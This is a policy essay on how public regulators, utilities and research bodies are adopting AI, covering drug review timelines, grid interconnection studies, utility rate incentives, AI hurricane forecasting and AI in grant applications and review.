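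On rough averages from before modern AI, a drug takes 13.5 years to develop and launch, though individual drugs vary a great deal. Trials take 6.5 of those years, or 48%, while review and launch take 11%. If a regulator halved the time for review and launch, a typical drug would still take 12 years and nine months.

If AI cut discovery to one year, the total would fall to ten years. Trials would then take up nearly two-thirds of that time, and designing drugs faster would not shorten the wait for patients to finish treatment.

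The FDA has tried to shorten the review itself. Its national priority voucher, launched under Makary, aimed for decisions in one to two months, rather than the year or so a standard application takes. By November 2026 the agency had quietly shelved the programme, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

A regulator can save more time by changing its requirements for trials. It might let a company combine two phases, or it might accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Relying on early signs carries a risk, because some drugs shrink tumours without extending life.

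Pfizer's Covid vaccine shows how much time developers and regulators can save in unusual conditions. The FDA authorised it for emergency use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA's review took three weeks, but most of the time saved came from overlapping the trials and making doses before the results were in. Infections were also so common that the main trial produced results within four months. A trial of a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's cannot go that fast, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients get worse.

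By July 2026 the US health department had a plan, Operation Trialblazer, to speed up trials. The plan addresses the longest part of the process, but Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, doubts that it will remove every avoidable delay.

AI might help most by choosing better drugs to test. In the Eli Lilly figures, only about 12% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. If AI raised that to 24%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if trials got no faster. The regulator would need to review nearly twice as many applications. It would have some warning, because a drug that starts trials today usually reaches the reviewers six or seven years later.

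### More complaints and requests

Offices that handle complaints or requests from the public get no advance notice of new AI tools, because anyone can use a new chatbot to write to them the day it is released. The National Audit Office warned in 2026 that AI could bring public bodies more repeated and low-quality submissions, and frauds that are harder to detect. Its guide doesn't include counts of these, and reliable counts are scarce.

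The FDA gets about 12,000 requests a year under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for government records. An official said in May 2026 that the number is growing by 20% a year (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). At that rate, requests will double in less than four years. The official did not attribute the increase to AI.

The same official said AI lets the FDA process these requests 85% more efficiently. If this means the same staff can answer 85% more requests, growth in requests will use up the gain in a little over three years. If it means each request takes 85% less time, the gain will last about ten years. The FDA should publish the hours spent on each request to show which is true, since that determines when it will need more staff.

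Better evidence of AI use comes from the complaints that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau receives about American banks and lenders. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues used word patterns to estimate that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024. The bureau received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024.

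AI probably caused less than half of the surge. Even if 18% of all the 2024 complaints came from people using AI, and none of them would have complained without it, AI would account for fewer than 600,000 of the extra 1.5 million complaints. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many of these people would have complained anyway. The share of complaints from people using AI could be much higher now, because models have improved since 2024 and more people use them.

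Some of the extra complaints may be worth having. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas where people had less education, which suggests that chatbots help people who find official letters hard to write. A fee or longer form would reduce complaints but could also deter these people. Offices could instead use software to group near-identical complaints, so an official investigates the problem once and replies to everyone.

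### Approving products that keep changing

Regulators also have to approve AI products, which, unlike pills, can change after approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

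This should work well when a company retrains a scan reader on images from a new machine. It is less suitable when a company replaces the general-purpose model inside a product, because the new model may behave in ways nobody thought to include in the plan.

Britain is considering a broader change. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission argues that existing rules suit products that change little and can be assessed once. An AI tool may perform differently from one hospital to another, depending on each hospital's data and staff.

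The expert commission on healthcare AI regulation wants regulation to match a product's risk and to continue for as long as the product is in use. It recommends faster access to safe tools, continuous monitoring, public safety information and stronger powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government and the MHRA still have to decide which recommendations to adopt.

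HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. But people who are happy with the rules have less reason to respond, so the general public may be less dissatisfied.

Monitoring would work much better if hospitals shared their results. Suppose an update raises a tool's error rate from 5% to 8%. A hospital that checks 100 cases would expect eight errors instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. Fifty hospitals that each checked 100 cases would together expect 400 errors instead of 250, which is very unlikely to be chance. But hospitals in the English chest-scan programme struggled to produce even basic performance figures, so the regulator's plan depends on hospitals fixing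 their records, which the regulator does not control.

### Utah's staged approval

Utah is testing a way to gradually reduce human checks on AI. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review decisions after they are made, and after that they check a weekly sample, according to the October 2026 report *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review.

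This lets patients use the system while the state collects evidence about it, and doctors spend less time on it as the evidence grows. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most mistakes should do little harm. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

However, 500 patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 600 serious errors among 100,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a heart drug, so a state that extended the design to riskier medicines should also raise the thresholds.

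The weekly sample could also miss a problem for weeks. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of prescriptions were wrong, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one in a given week. Checking a larger sample after each software update would help, as would returning to full review whenever Nolla changed the underlying model.

### Does faster review lower standards?

The main objection to regulators moving faster is that they may miss dangers. Drug approval offers a partial test of this. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines, and reviews became much faster.

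Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern. They followed 222 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010, and 32% had a later safety problem, such as a serious new warning. These problems were more common among medicines approved close to a deadline.

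Yet Downing and colleagues found fewer problems among medicines the FDA had reviewed in less than 200 days. This is probably because quick reviews often involve simple cases with clear evidence, while reviewers who decide just before the deadline may have had doubts and run out of time. Neither study can prove this, since the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to review quickly. But the evidence suggests that rushing a difficult case is more dangerous than finishing an easy one early.

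Delay also harms patients who need the drug. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. That comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the gap is large enough to make a general policy of slow review hard to defend.

The fee law paid for more reviewers, whereas the FDA has adopted Elsa while struggling to fill jobs. If reviewers use the time Elsa saves to examine doubtful cases for longer, faster decisions won't necessarily lower standards. If the agency uses Elsa to meet the same deadlines with fewer experts, it will probably decide more of the difficult cases at the last minute.

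ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) adds that much innovation depends on trustworthy regulators. This is plausible, since a hospital that trusts an approval has less need to repeat the tests.

Nuclear regulators can't check their standards by counting what goes wrong later, because serious accidents are so rare that a careless review might have no visible effect for decades. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised senators that there would be "no rubber-stamping" as the agency speeds up. The agency could test that promise by having a second team repeat a small sample of reviews without AI or a deadline, then comparing the safety problems each team found.

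## Can electricity and water utilities adopt AI under their present rules?

In the most common system, the regulator of a private electricity or water company works out the company's allowed revenue, meaning what it may collect from customers, like this:

$$R = O + D + rB$$

$R$ is the year's revenue. $O$ is operating costs, such as wages and software subscriptions. $D$ is depreciation, the part of the cost of lines, pipes and other assets that customers repay that year. $B$ is the part of that cost they have not yet repaid, and $r$ is the permitted rate of return on it. Customers cover operating costs, but the company earns a return only on $B$.

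Suppose demand is growing in a town, and the electricity company can build a $100 million line that lasts 40 years or pay $3 million a year for software that gets more out of the existing lines. The company's permitted return is 8%, and raising the money costs it 6%. With the line, customers pay $10.5 million in the first year: $8 million in return and $2.5 million in depreciation. The company keeps $2 million after paying its lenders and investors. With the software, customers pay $3 million, but the company makes nothing.

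Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962, showing that a company has reason to use more capital than the cheapest method requires when its permitted return is higher than the cost of raising money. Later studies of company data found mixed evidence for the effect. A regulator can also refuse to let the company charge customers for an unnecessary line, but it must first know that the software would work.

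Timing also matters because many regulators set utilities' revenue several years ahead. If AI cuts maintenance costs in the first year of a five-year period, the company keeps the savings until the next review. But it also has to pay for any unplanned AI subscription out of its profits until then.

Software can replace some construction. California's grid operator uses automatic schemes that detect dangerous conditions on the network and correct them. The operator reports that these schemes have made room for about 21,000 megawatts of extra generation (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026, *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*). Such schemes are less common elsewhere in the United States. Grid operators run the high-voltage network, but other companies own the lines, and the operators sometimes cannot influence which technology those companies choose. Profit may partly explain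 the owners' choices, though Campbell and colleagues do not test this.

### Connecting a power plant to the grid

A new American power plant needs permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies what new equipment the connection would require and decides who pays for it, as Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains. The process dates from 2003, when the country had fewer and larger plants.

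The table shows the main steps and how automation has affected them at three grid operators: Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and MISO in the central United States, and PJM in the east. The MISO figure is from a federal commissioner's letter quoted in pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). The other figures are from Campbell and colleagues.

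| Step | What happens | Reported effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer submits technical details, a deposit and proof that it controls the site | SPP cut processing from 10 hours per request to 5 |
| Modelling | The operator builds a computer model of the grid | SPP cut this from 12 weeks to 2 |
| Impact study | The operator adds a group of proposed plants to the model, finds overloads, chooses upgrades and divides the cost | Software repeated a MISO study of nearly two years in 10 days |
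| Agreement | Engineers design the upgrades, and the developer signs or withdraws | PJM prepares legal documents faster |
| Construction | The developer builds the plant, and the owners of the lines upgrade the grid | No figures |

At the end of 2025, developers were in the queue to connect 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage to the grid, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. That is more than the capacity of all the power plants operating in the country. Developers who signed a connection agreement in 2025 had typically waited well over three years for it, and plants took more than five years to go from request to operation.

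Most of these plants will never be built. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was running. Withdrawals also delay other projects. When a developer sees its share of the cost and drops out, the operator may have to repeat the study, because the remaining plants need different upgrades or must split the bill differently.

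This helps explain why MISO is still late. Its software produced "largely similar results" to the earlier study, but by June 2026 MISO had announced further delays for the groups of plants that applied in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A new study would probably also take longer than ten days, because the software was repeating a finished study and did not have to wait for developers to correct their data or make decisions.

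Campbell and colleagues found no strong evidence by June 2026 that plants were connecting faster. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which has slightly later figures, reports that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026. AI may have helped, but operators had also hired staff and demanded larger deposits, and developers had withdrawn more than 700 gigawatts of projects in 2025. Federal rules, which used to require only "reasonable efforts" from operators, now set deadlines for the studies and penalise operators that miss them.

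### PJM and Google's Tapestry

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In April 2025 it began working with Google and Tapestry, a Google project that builds software for electricity grids. One result is HyperQ, an AI tool that helps PJM's staff review application documents.

PJM used HyperQ on the first group of plants in its reformed process. Developers submitted 811 applications by the 27 April 2026 deadline, and PJM accepted 715 of them, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM's New Interconnection Process* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that the first study phase began on 28 September with 617 projects. There is no measured time saving yet. PJM plans to evaluate HyperQ throughout this first cycle, which it expects to finish in 2028.

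Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy have had success with AI in parts of the process. They may well have, but faster document review can save only part of the five months between the deadline and the first study.

Automating the studies themselves could save more. In an earlier group of PJM projects, the first two impact studies took an average of 117 and 185 days, or about ten months in total, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). If a plant takes five years to go from request to operation, making both studies instant would save about a sixth of that time.

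After the studies, developers still face delays that a grid operator cannot remove. As of September 2026, PJM had signed agreements for 49 gigawatts of generation, but many of those projects were waiting for state permits or equipment, or were not going ahead. Between 2018 and 2023, at least 30% of large American wind and solar projects were canceled while developers were seeking sites and permits, largely because of local opposition and zoning, according to Campbell and colleagues.

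Developers also dispute the costs they are assigned. The energy company RWE complained to the federal regulator after PJM assigned it a $71.6 million grid upgrade. The regulator rejected the complaint in March 2026 but encouraged PJM to consider making costs less uncertain. Developers rely on study results to decide whether to commit more money or leave and pay a penalty, so automated studies could make such disputes worse if developers cannot reproduce the results.

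SPP will plan major upgrades in advance and charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt to use them, so each later study has to cover only the local equipment. SPP expects developers to get an agreement within 180 days of the application deadline, compared with at least a year under the old process. The new process takes full effect in 2027, but developers may stay away if the fee is too high.

PJM has proposed a single one-year study for new power plants and large electricity users such as data centres (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The proposal could save more time than HyperQ if it works, but it needs the federal regulator's approval.

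### Finding lead pipes in Flint

A city-owned water system has no shareholders who profit when it builds things, but it can still abandon a tool that works. After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, in 2014, the city had to replace the dangerous pipes connecting homes to the water mains, but its records of their locations were often wrong. University researchers built a machine-learning model that used property records and the results of earlier digs to predict which homes had the dangerous pipes.

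In 2017 crews dug at 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%, Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic in 2019. In 2018 the city hired a new contractor and stopped using the model. Officials had come under pressure to leave nobody out, and crews began digging at every home on a block. By mid-December 2018 they had dug at 10,531 properties and found 1,567 pipes to replace, or 15%.

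The rate would probably have fallen anyway, because crews had already visited many of the most likely homes. Residents also had good reason to want proof, because a family could go on drinking contaminated water if the model wrongly rated their home as safe and nobody checked. But the city could have used the model to decide where to dig first and still checked every home eventually. A 2019 legal settlement required Flint to resume using the model.

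Leak-detection software can run into the profit problem instead. If a private water company stops enough leaks to avoid building a reservoir, its customers save money, but the company loses the return it would have earned on the reservoir.

### Unapproved AI in Australian utilities

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, examined how employees use AI without their organisation's approval. They interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers and technology leaders, between December 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees came from 27 Australian organisations: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. At least 13 were in the public sector.

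Several interviewees blamed long planning cycles for slow official adoption. One said that an organisation that plans five years at a time is "not nimble enough" to benefit from new technology. Another said that, under four-year regulatory cycles, an organisation could miss an opportunity if it had not anticipated the investment early enough.

Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations reported that employees were already using AI without approval, and some put the share at 80% or 90% of staff. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early, but its managers may not know what people do on their phones. The estimates are guesses, so the interviews can't show how many employees use these tools, but they are good evidence that managers know about the practice and often tolerate it.

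Most of this use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, summarising documents and looking up regulations, with some coding. Interviewees knew of nobody secretly running AI agents or using AI in safety-critical work. But some employees had uploaded engineering drawings, and one organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month about possible data leaks. Interviewees described the incidents as minor, though people responsible for security have some reason to play down a leak.

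Some organisations did not buy an approved tool because of the cost. If an assistant costs $360 a year per employee, a utility with 2,000 staff would pay $720,000 a year. That is small compared with the cost of a pipeline, but it is an operating cost. If the regulator did not allow for it in the last review, the company has to find the money elsewhere until the next one. Meanwhile, employees can use free tools, which cost the company nothing unless something goes wrong.

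Several organisations found that providing an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, reduced the use of unapproved tools but did not end it. Many interviewees doubted that blocking those tools would work better, since people could switch to their own phones, where the employer could not see their use. A regulator could help by letting utilities recover the cost of an approved tool between reviews, with a cap to protect customers.

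### Why utilities have reason to be careful

A software fault contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people. The alarm system in an Ohio utility's control room failed without the operators noticing, so they missed early signs of trouble. Failures then spread from line to line across eight states and part of Canada. The alarm system did not use AI, but the blackout shows how much damage an unnoticed software failure can do on a grid.

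Security rules in Australia and elsewhere require operators of essential services to manage their risks and report cyberattacks. To comply, a utility has to know what its systems do and work out what went wrong after an incident. AI suppliers make this harder when they change a model without notice, as one of the Australian interviewees complained. If a model's advice leads an operator to open the wrong switch, investigators may be unable to test the version that gave the advice.

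These are good reasons to spend months testing AI that controls pumps or circuit breakers, and to have it advise operators before letting it act alone. They are much weaker reasons to delay a tool that drafts reports from public documents. Connection studies fall in between, because a missed overload could be dangerous, but engineers can check the software's answer before anyone builds anything.

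### Paying utilities for results

New York State tried to make avoiding construction more profitable for utilities. Con Edison, New York City's electricity company, expected rising demand in parts of Brooklyn and Queens to require a new substation and related work costing about $1 billion. In 2014 the state regulator let it spend up to $200 million on alternatives, including efficient lighting, batteries and payments to customers who used less power at busy times. Con Edison could earn its normal return on this spending, and up to one percentage point more if it met certain targets.

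The company put off the substation, and in 2017 the regulator extended the programme. Slower growth in demand may also have helped delay the substation, but the programme did get a large utility to try something cheaper on a meaningful scale.

Even with the bonus, the cheaper plan was probably less profitable for Con Edison than the substation. If the permitted return is two percentage points above the cost of raising money, as in the earlier example, $1 billion of construction earns the company $20 million in the first year. The alternatives would earn at most $6 million, including the bonus. Con Edison may have agreed for other reasons, such as goodwill with its regulator or better uses for its capital.

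A regulator can instead let the company keep part of what it saves. In the example of the $100 million line, software saved customers $7.5 million in the first year. If the company kept 30% of that, it would make $2.25 million, slightly more than the $2 million from the line, and customers would still be $5.25 million better off.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has used a version of this for electricity networks since the 2010s. It gives companies a return on a fixed share of their total spending, whether they spend it on software or cables, and lets them keep part of any underspend. This also rewards companies for exaggerating their cost forecasts. The National Audit Office concluded in 2020 that customers had paid more than they needed to, partly because Ofgem had set budgets too generously. A regulator therefore needs to estimate for itself what the line would have cost, and whether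 anyone would have built it, before sharing the savings from AI.

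## Can public research bodies make good use of AI?

The National Hurricane Center, the American government office that forecasts tropical storms, took up AI unusually fast. Its staff spent 2024 and 2025 testing AI weather models and learning how far to trust them, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters first used these models in their daily work in the 2025 season, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) in *Forecast Verification Report*.

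Traditional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes an AI model that produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's chips, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

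DeepMind published its results in Nature in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Live seasons are a stricter test, because nobody yet knows where the storms will go. The 2025 results below come from Cangialosi and colleagues, and those for 2026 from Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*:

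| DeepMind's model against the center's official forecasts | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better up to three days ahead | About equal at most times, worse at 12 hours and four days |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better from two to five days ahead | No clear advantage |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | Better by up to 30% at five days | About equal |

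The 2026 figures mostly concern the Pacific. The Atlantic was so quiet that its first hurricane, Isaias, formed only in October, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first forecast one towards Louisiana. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

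Forecasters can see the model's output but don't simply copy it, partly because computer forecasts can swing back and forth every six hours, and a county cannot keep starting and cancelling an evacuation. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, were the most accurate overall but jumped around at first. Still, a 30% gap at five days is large, and the center may be giving the model too little weight at that range.

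Any public benefit from AI should appear in the official forecast, which is the one people receive. In 2025 the center's errors in predicting the paths of eastern Pacific storms were 15–30% below their five-year average. Those storms were also easier to predict than usual, as shown by a very simple model whose errors fell by 5–15% at most ranges. AI may explain some of the remaining improvement, but there are no official forecasts of those storms made without it for comparison. Better forecasts also save lives only if officials and residents act on them.

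### Why the center could move quickly

The center already had the knowledge that absorptive capacity depends on. Its forecasters compare many models every six hours, and each model predicts the storm's position and wind strength at set times. The DeepMind model gave them the same kind of forecast, so they already knew how to read it. They used it alongside the physics models, so they still had other forecasts if the AI forecast was bad.

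Forecasters also find out within five days whether a five-day forecast was right. After each season the center checks every forecast against its best reconstruction of the storm, and calculates a measure called skill:

$$s=100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's error, and $e_b$ is the error of a simple baseline model that uses only the storm's current behavior and the behavior of past storms. If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 60, the skill is 70%.

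The baseline helps separate bad forecasting from difficult weather. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the center's errors in predicting storms' strength were 40–50% above average for forecasts made two and a half days or more ahead. The baseline's errors rose by as much as 90%, because so many storms strengthened suddenly, and the center's skill stayed near its record high. Without a baseline, an agency might have blamed its new AI tools for the larger errors.

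The center also helped build the model. Several of the center's scientists co-wrote the Nature paper, including Cangialosi, who also leads the official check on forecasts. That overlap is less worrying because the checks compare published forecasts with where storms went, rather than relying on opinion. Google has since released the model's code and weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a weather agency could run it without a contract with Google.

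Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows how well the combination can work. Four days before landfall, the center predicted a major hurricane over the west of the island and missed its path by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency. DeepMind's model did about as well or slightly better. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, calls this promising but warns against judging any model by one storm, since the traditional models did better on others.

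### Europe's own model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, built its own AI model and runs it alongside its physics model. In 2025 the AI model predicted the paths of Atlantic hurricanes better than the physics model but had no skill at predicting their strength, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted its strength forecasts because its path forecasts were good would have badly underestimated dangerous storms.

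The centre traced part of the problem to training. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared versions of the model, some of which had been trained to forecast several steps ahead from their own earlier output. This training improved the predicted paths but made the forecast storms far too weak. A version trained without it kept most of the gain on paths and matched the physics model on strength.

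*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) describes a cheaper remedy, which adjusts the forecast after the model has run. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut errors in forecast storm strength to about a third, Lowry reports. It does not yet work on the sets of many forecasts that hurricane specialists prefer. The centre could find and start to repair the model's weakness in forecasting storm strength because it had its own modellers and a physics model to compare against.

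### When AI writes the grant application

Research funders have a much harder job than forecasters. A panel may wait ten years to learn whether a project was worth funding, and it never learns what the rejected projects would have found. Funders therefore have no quick way to score whether a reviewer, AI or human, chose well.

AI first reached these funders through grant applications. Yifan Qian and colleagues studied published awards from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), as well as proposals to both agencies from two large American universities. They estimated AI use from the wording and found that it rose sharply from 2023. Applications with more AI writing were more similar to work the same agency had recently funded. They were also more likely to be funded by the NIH, but not by the NSF.

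This doesn't prove that AI helped anyone win a grant, because researchers who use it may differ in other ways from those who don't. The similarity to earlier work is more worrying, because if AI helps everyone write the kind of proposal that won last year, panels may see more polished applications and fewer unusual ones.

In July 2025 the NIH announced that, starting that September, each lead investigator could submit at most six applications a year. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The NIH also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. This rule is much harder to enforce than the limit on applications because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes.

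The NIH acknowledged that few investigators submitted more than six applications a year, so the limit stops extreme cases but does little about a general rise. If 1,000 investigators average 1.5 applications each, the agency receives 1,500, but the rule would allow 6,000. The cap also treats six careful proposals and six careless ones alike. The European Research Council targets quality instead, by making applicants whose proposals score badly wait a year or two before trying again. This discourages weak drafts, but a harsh or mistaken panel can also keep a good scientist from reapplying for up to two years.

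Funders have been slower to let AI judge proposals. Both the NIH and the NSF forbid its use in peer review, according to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026). The "la Caixa" Foundation, a private funder in Spain, has tried using software trained on past applications to flag proposals that are unlikely to succeed. People check the flagged proposals before rejecting any. This could save reviewers a good deal of reading. But software that learns from past decisions may also favour familiar ideas, while applicants' own use of AI is pushing them towards familiar ideas too.

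### A simulation of AI reviewers

Ray's July 2026 paper uses a mathematical model to simulate what could happen if a funder used AI to review proposals. It contains no observations of a real agency. Scientists in the model can behave normally, or they can refuse to review, send in more proposals, or do both. Members of the public can accept AI review, reject it or go to court. People tend to copy others who are doing better. The agency responds to a backlog by using more AI, and to refusals by paying reviewers more.

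The share of its possible AI reviewing that the agency needs to use is

$$\phi=\frac{r+\chi p}{\beta}$$

where $r$ is the share of scientists who refuse to review and $p$ is the share who send in more proposals. If everyone does so, the extra proposals equal $\chi$ times the normal load, and Ray sets $\chi$ at 1.5. $\beta$ is the amount of reviewing AI could do at full use, compared with the whole human pool. Ray assumes that the agency can never use more than 85% of it.

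In the main scenario, hardly anyone refuses to review, but every scientist sends more proposals because each gains from an extra one while everyone shares the delay. The load reaches 2.5 times normal. Human reviewers can handle the normal load and AI adds capacity for about 0.6 times that amount, so more than a third of the proposals go unreviewed. Ray found the same outcome whether scientists were protesting against political interference or just taking an opportunity. The same could happen if proposals became easier to write, so the result could matter even where scientists have no grievance.

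AI clears the backlog only if

$$\beta\,\phi_{\max}\geq\chi$$

AI must be able to add at least as much reviewing as the extra work requires. With Ray's numbers, AI would have to do one and a half times as much reviewing as all the human reviewers combined. The agency must also be able to pay for the AI, and lawsuits must not force the agency to switch it off.

Current models can read proposals in minutes, so volume may not be the difficulty, even at one and a half times the human pool. That doesn't mean they can pick the best science. Ray doubts that limiting applications would work, because so many scientists could each send the maximum. But the formula suggests that a tight enough limit would help. If it held the extra load to about 60% of normal, even the weak AI in the main scenario could keep up.

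Clearing the backlog would not make people trust the decisions. In the model, trust grows when the public accepts AI review and shrinks with rejection, lawsuits and political interference. The number of proposals reviewed does not affect it directly. Ray reran the main scenario with public acceptance rebuilding trust in AI review about twice as fast, as might happen if the agency consulted people and explained the system. Trust recovered completely, but the backlog was exactly as bad as before. Conversely, a real funder could rank 10,000 proposals over a weekend, and rejected applicants might still suspect that a politician had chosen the criteria.

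Some of this separation comes from the way Ray wrote the equations. Ray also tried versions in which a backlog damages trust, or low trust cuts the budget or restricts AI, and capacity and trust could still recover separately. But the simulation's most striking outcome, a "zombie" agency that processes every proposal while nobody trusts it, depends on how the simulation models chance. It appeared in about one run in six under one method, but in none of 100 runs under the more standard one. In 62 of those 100 runs the agency lost both capacity and trust, and in the other 38 it kept trust but not capacity.

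Ray did not estimate the model's settings from real agencies, and the model reduces the quality of AI review to a single number. It can't show how likely any of these outcomes is. A funder could learn more by having AI score a few hundred old proposals and comparing its scores with the human panels', and by asking applicants whether they would accept an AI-assisted decision that came with reasons and a right of appeal.

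### Computers for public science

National laboratories have an advantage over most public bodies because they have run some of the world's largest computers for decades and employ people who know how to use them. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build on this advantage through the Genesis Mission. The plan is to join the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic experiments into one platform.

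The order set a 270-day deadline, which fell in August 2026, to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem. It provided no funding. The department announced about $320 million of investments in December 2025 and a $293 million competition for research teams in March 2026. Together that is roughly 7% of what its Office of Science spends in a year, though the department might have spent some of it on similar work anyway.

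The laboratories are also getting computers through deals with suppliers. In October 2025 the department announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, one with 100,000 Nvidia chips and the other with 10,000.

In its first months, the mission produced mainly inputs: grants, partnerships, a list of scientific challenges and orders for computers. These are reasonable first steps, but they measure adoption rather than benefits. A better measure would be whether a laboratory used the platform to find, say, a battery material that worked in an independent test, and how much sooner it did so than a similar team without it.

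University researchers need access to computing power too. The NSF's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, shares computing time and software from government and companies. It supported several hundred projects in its first two years. Britain opened its £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025. Such schemes are most useful to scientists who could not otherwise afford the chips, and less useful to a biologist who already has more predictions than the laboratory can test.

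### Who tests what AI proposes?

In materials science, AI can suggest new compounds far faster than laboratories can test them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of about 380,000 stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or electronics. In the same year the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, which was very quick by normal standards. At that rate, one such laboratory would still need about 300 years to attempt all of DeepMind's crystals.

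The results were also hard to check. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data in 2024 and concluded that it had found no new materials. The software had often misread the X-ray patterns that show what a sample contains, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably versions of known ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended the robots' work but accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better.

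Current models would probably catch more of these mistakes, so expert checking may become less of an obstacle. But heating a powder takes as long as it did before, as does testing whether a battery still holds its charge after 1,000 cycles. Experiments therefore look like a more lasting limit in this field than human review. More robotic laboratories would ease this limit, so they are a sensible part of the Genesis Mission.

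Money limits other fields more directly. In July 2025 the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, said it would fund only applications scoring in about the top 4% for the rest of its financial year, partly because of a new policy of paying for more multi-year grants up front. Faster review would have given applicants earlier decisions but no more grants. If AI had doubled the number of good cancer proposals, the institute could not have funded twice as many.

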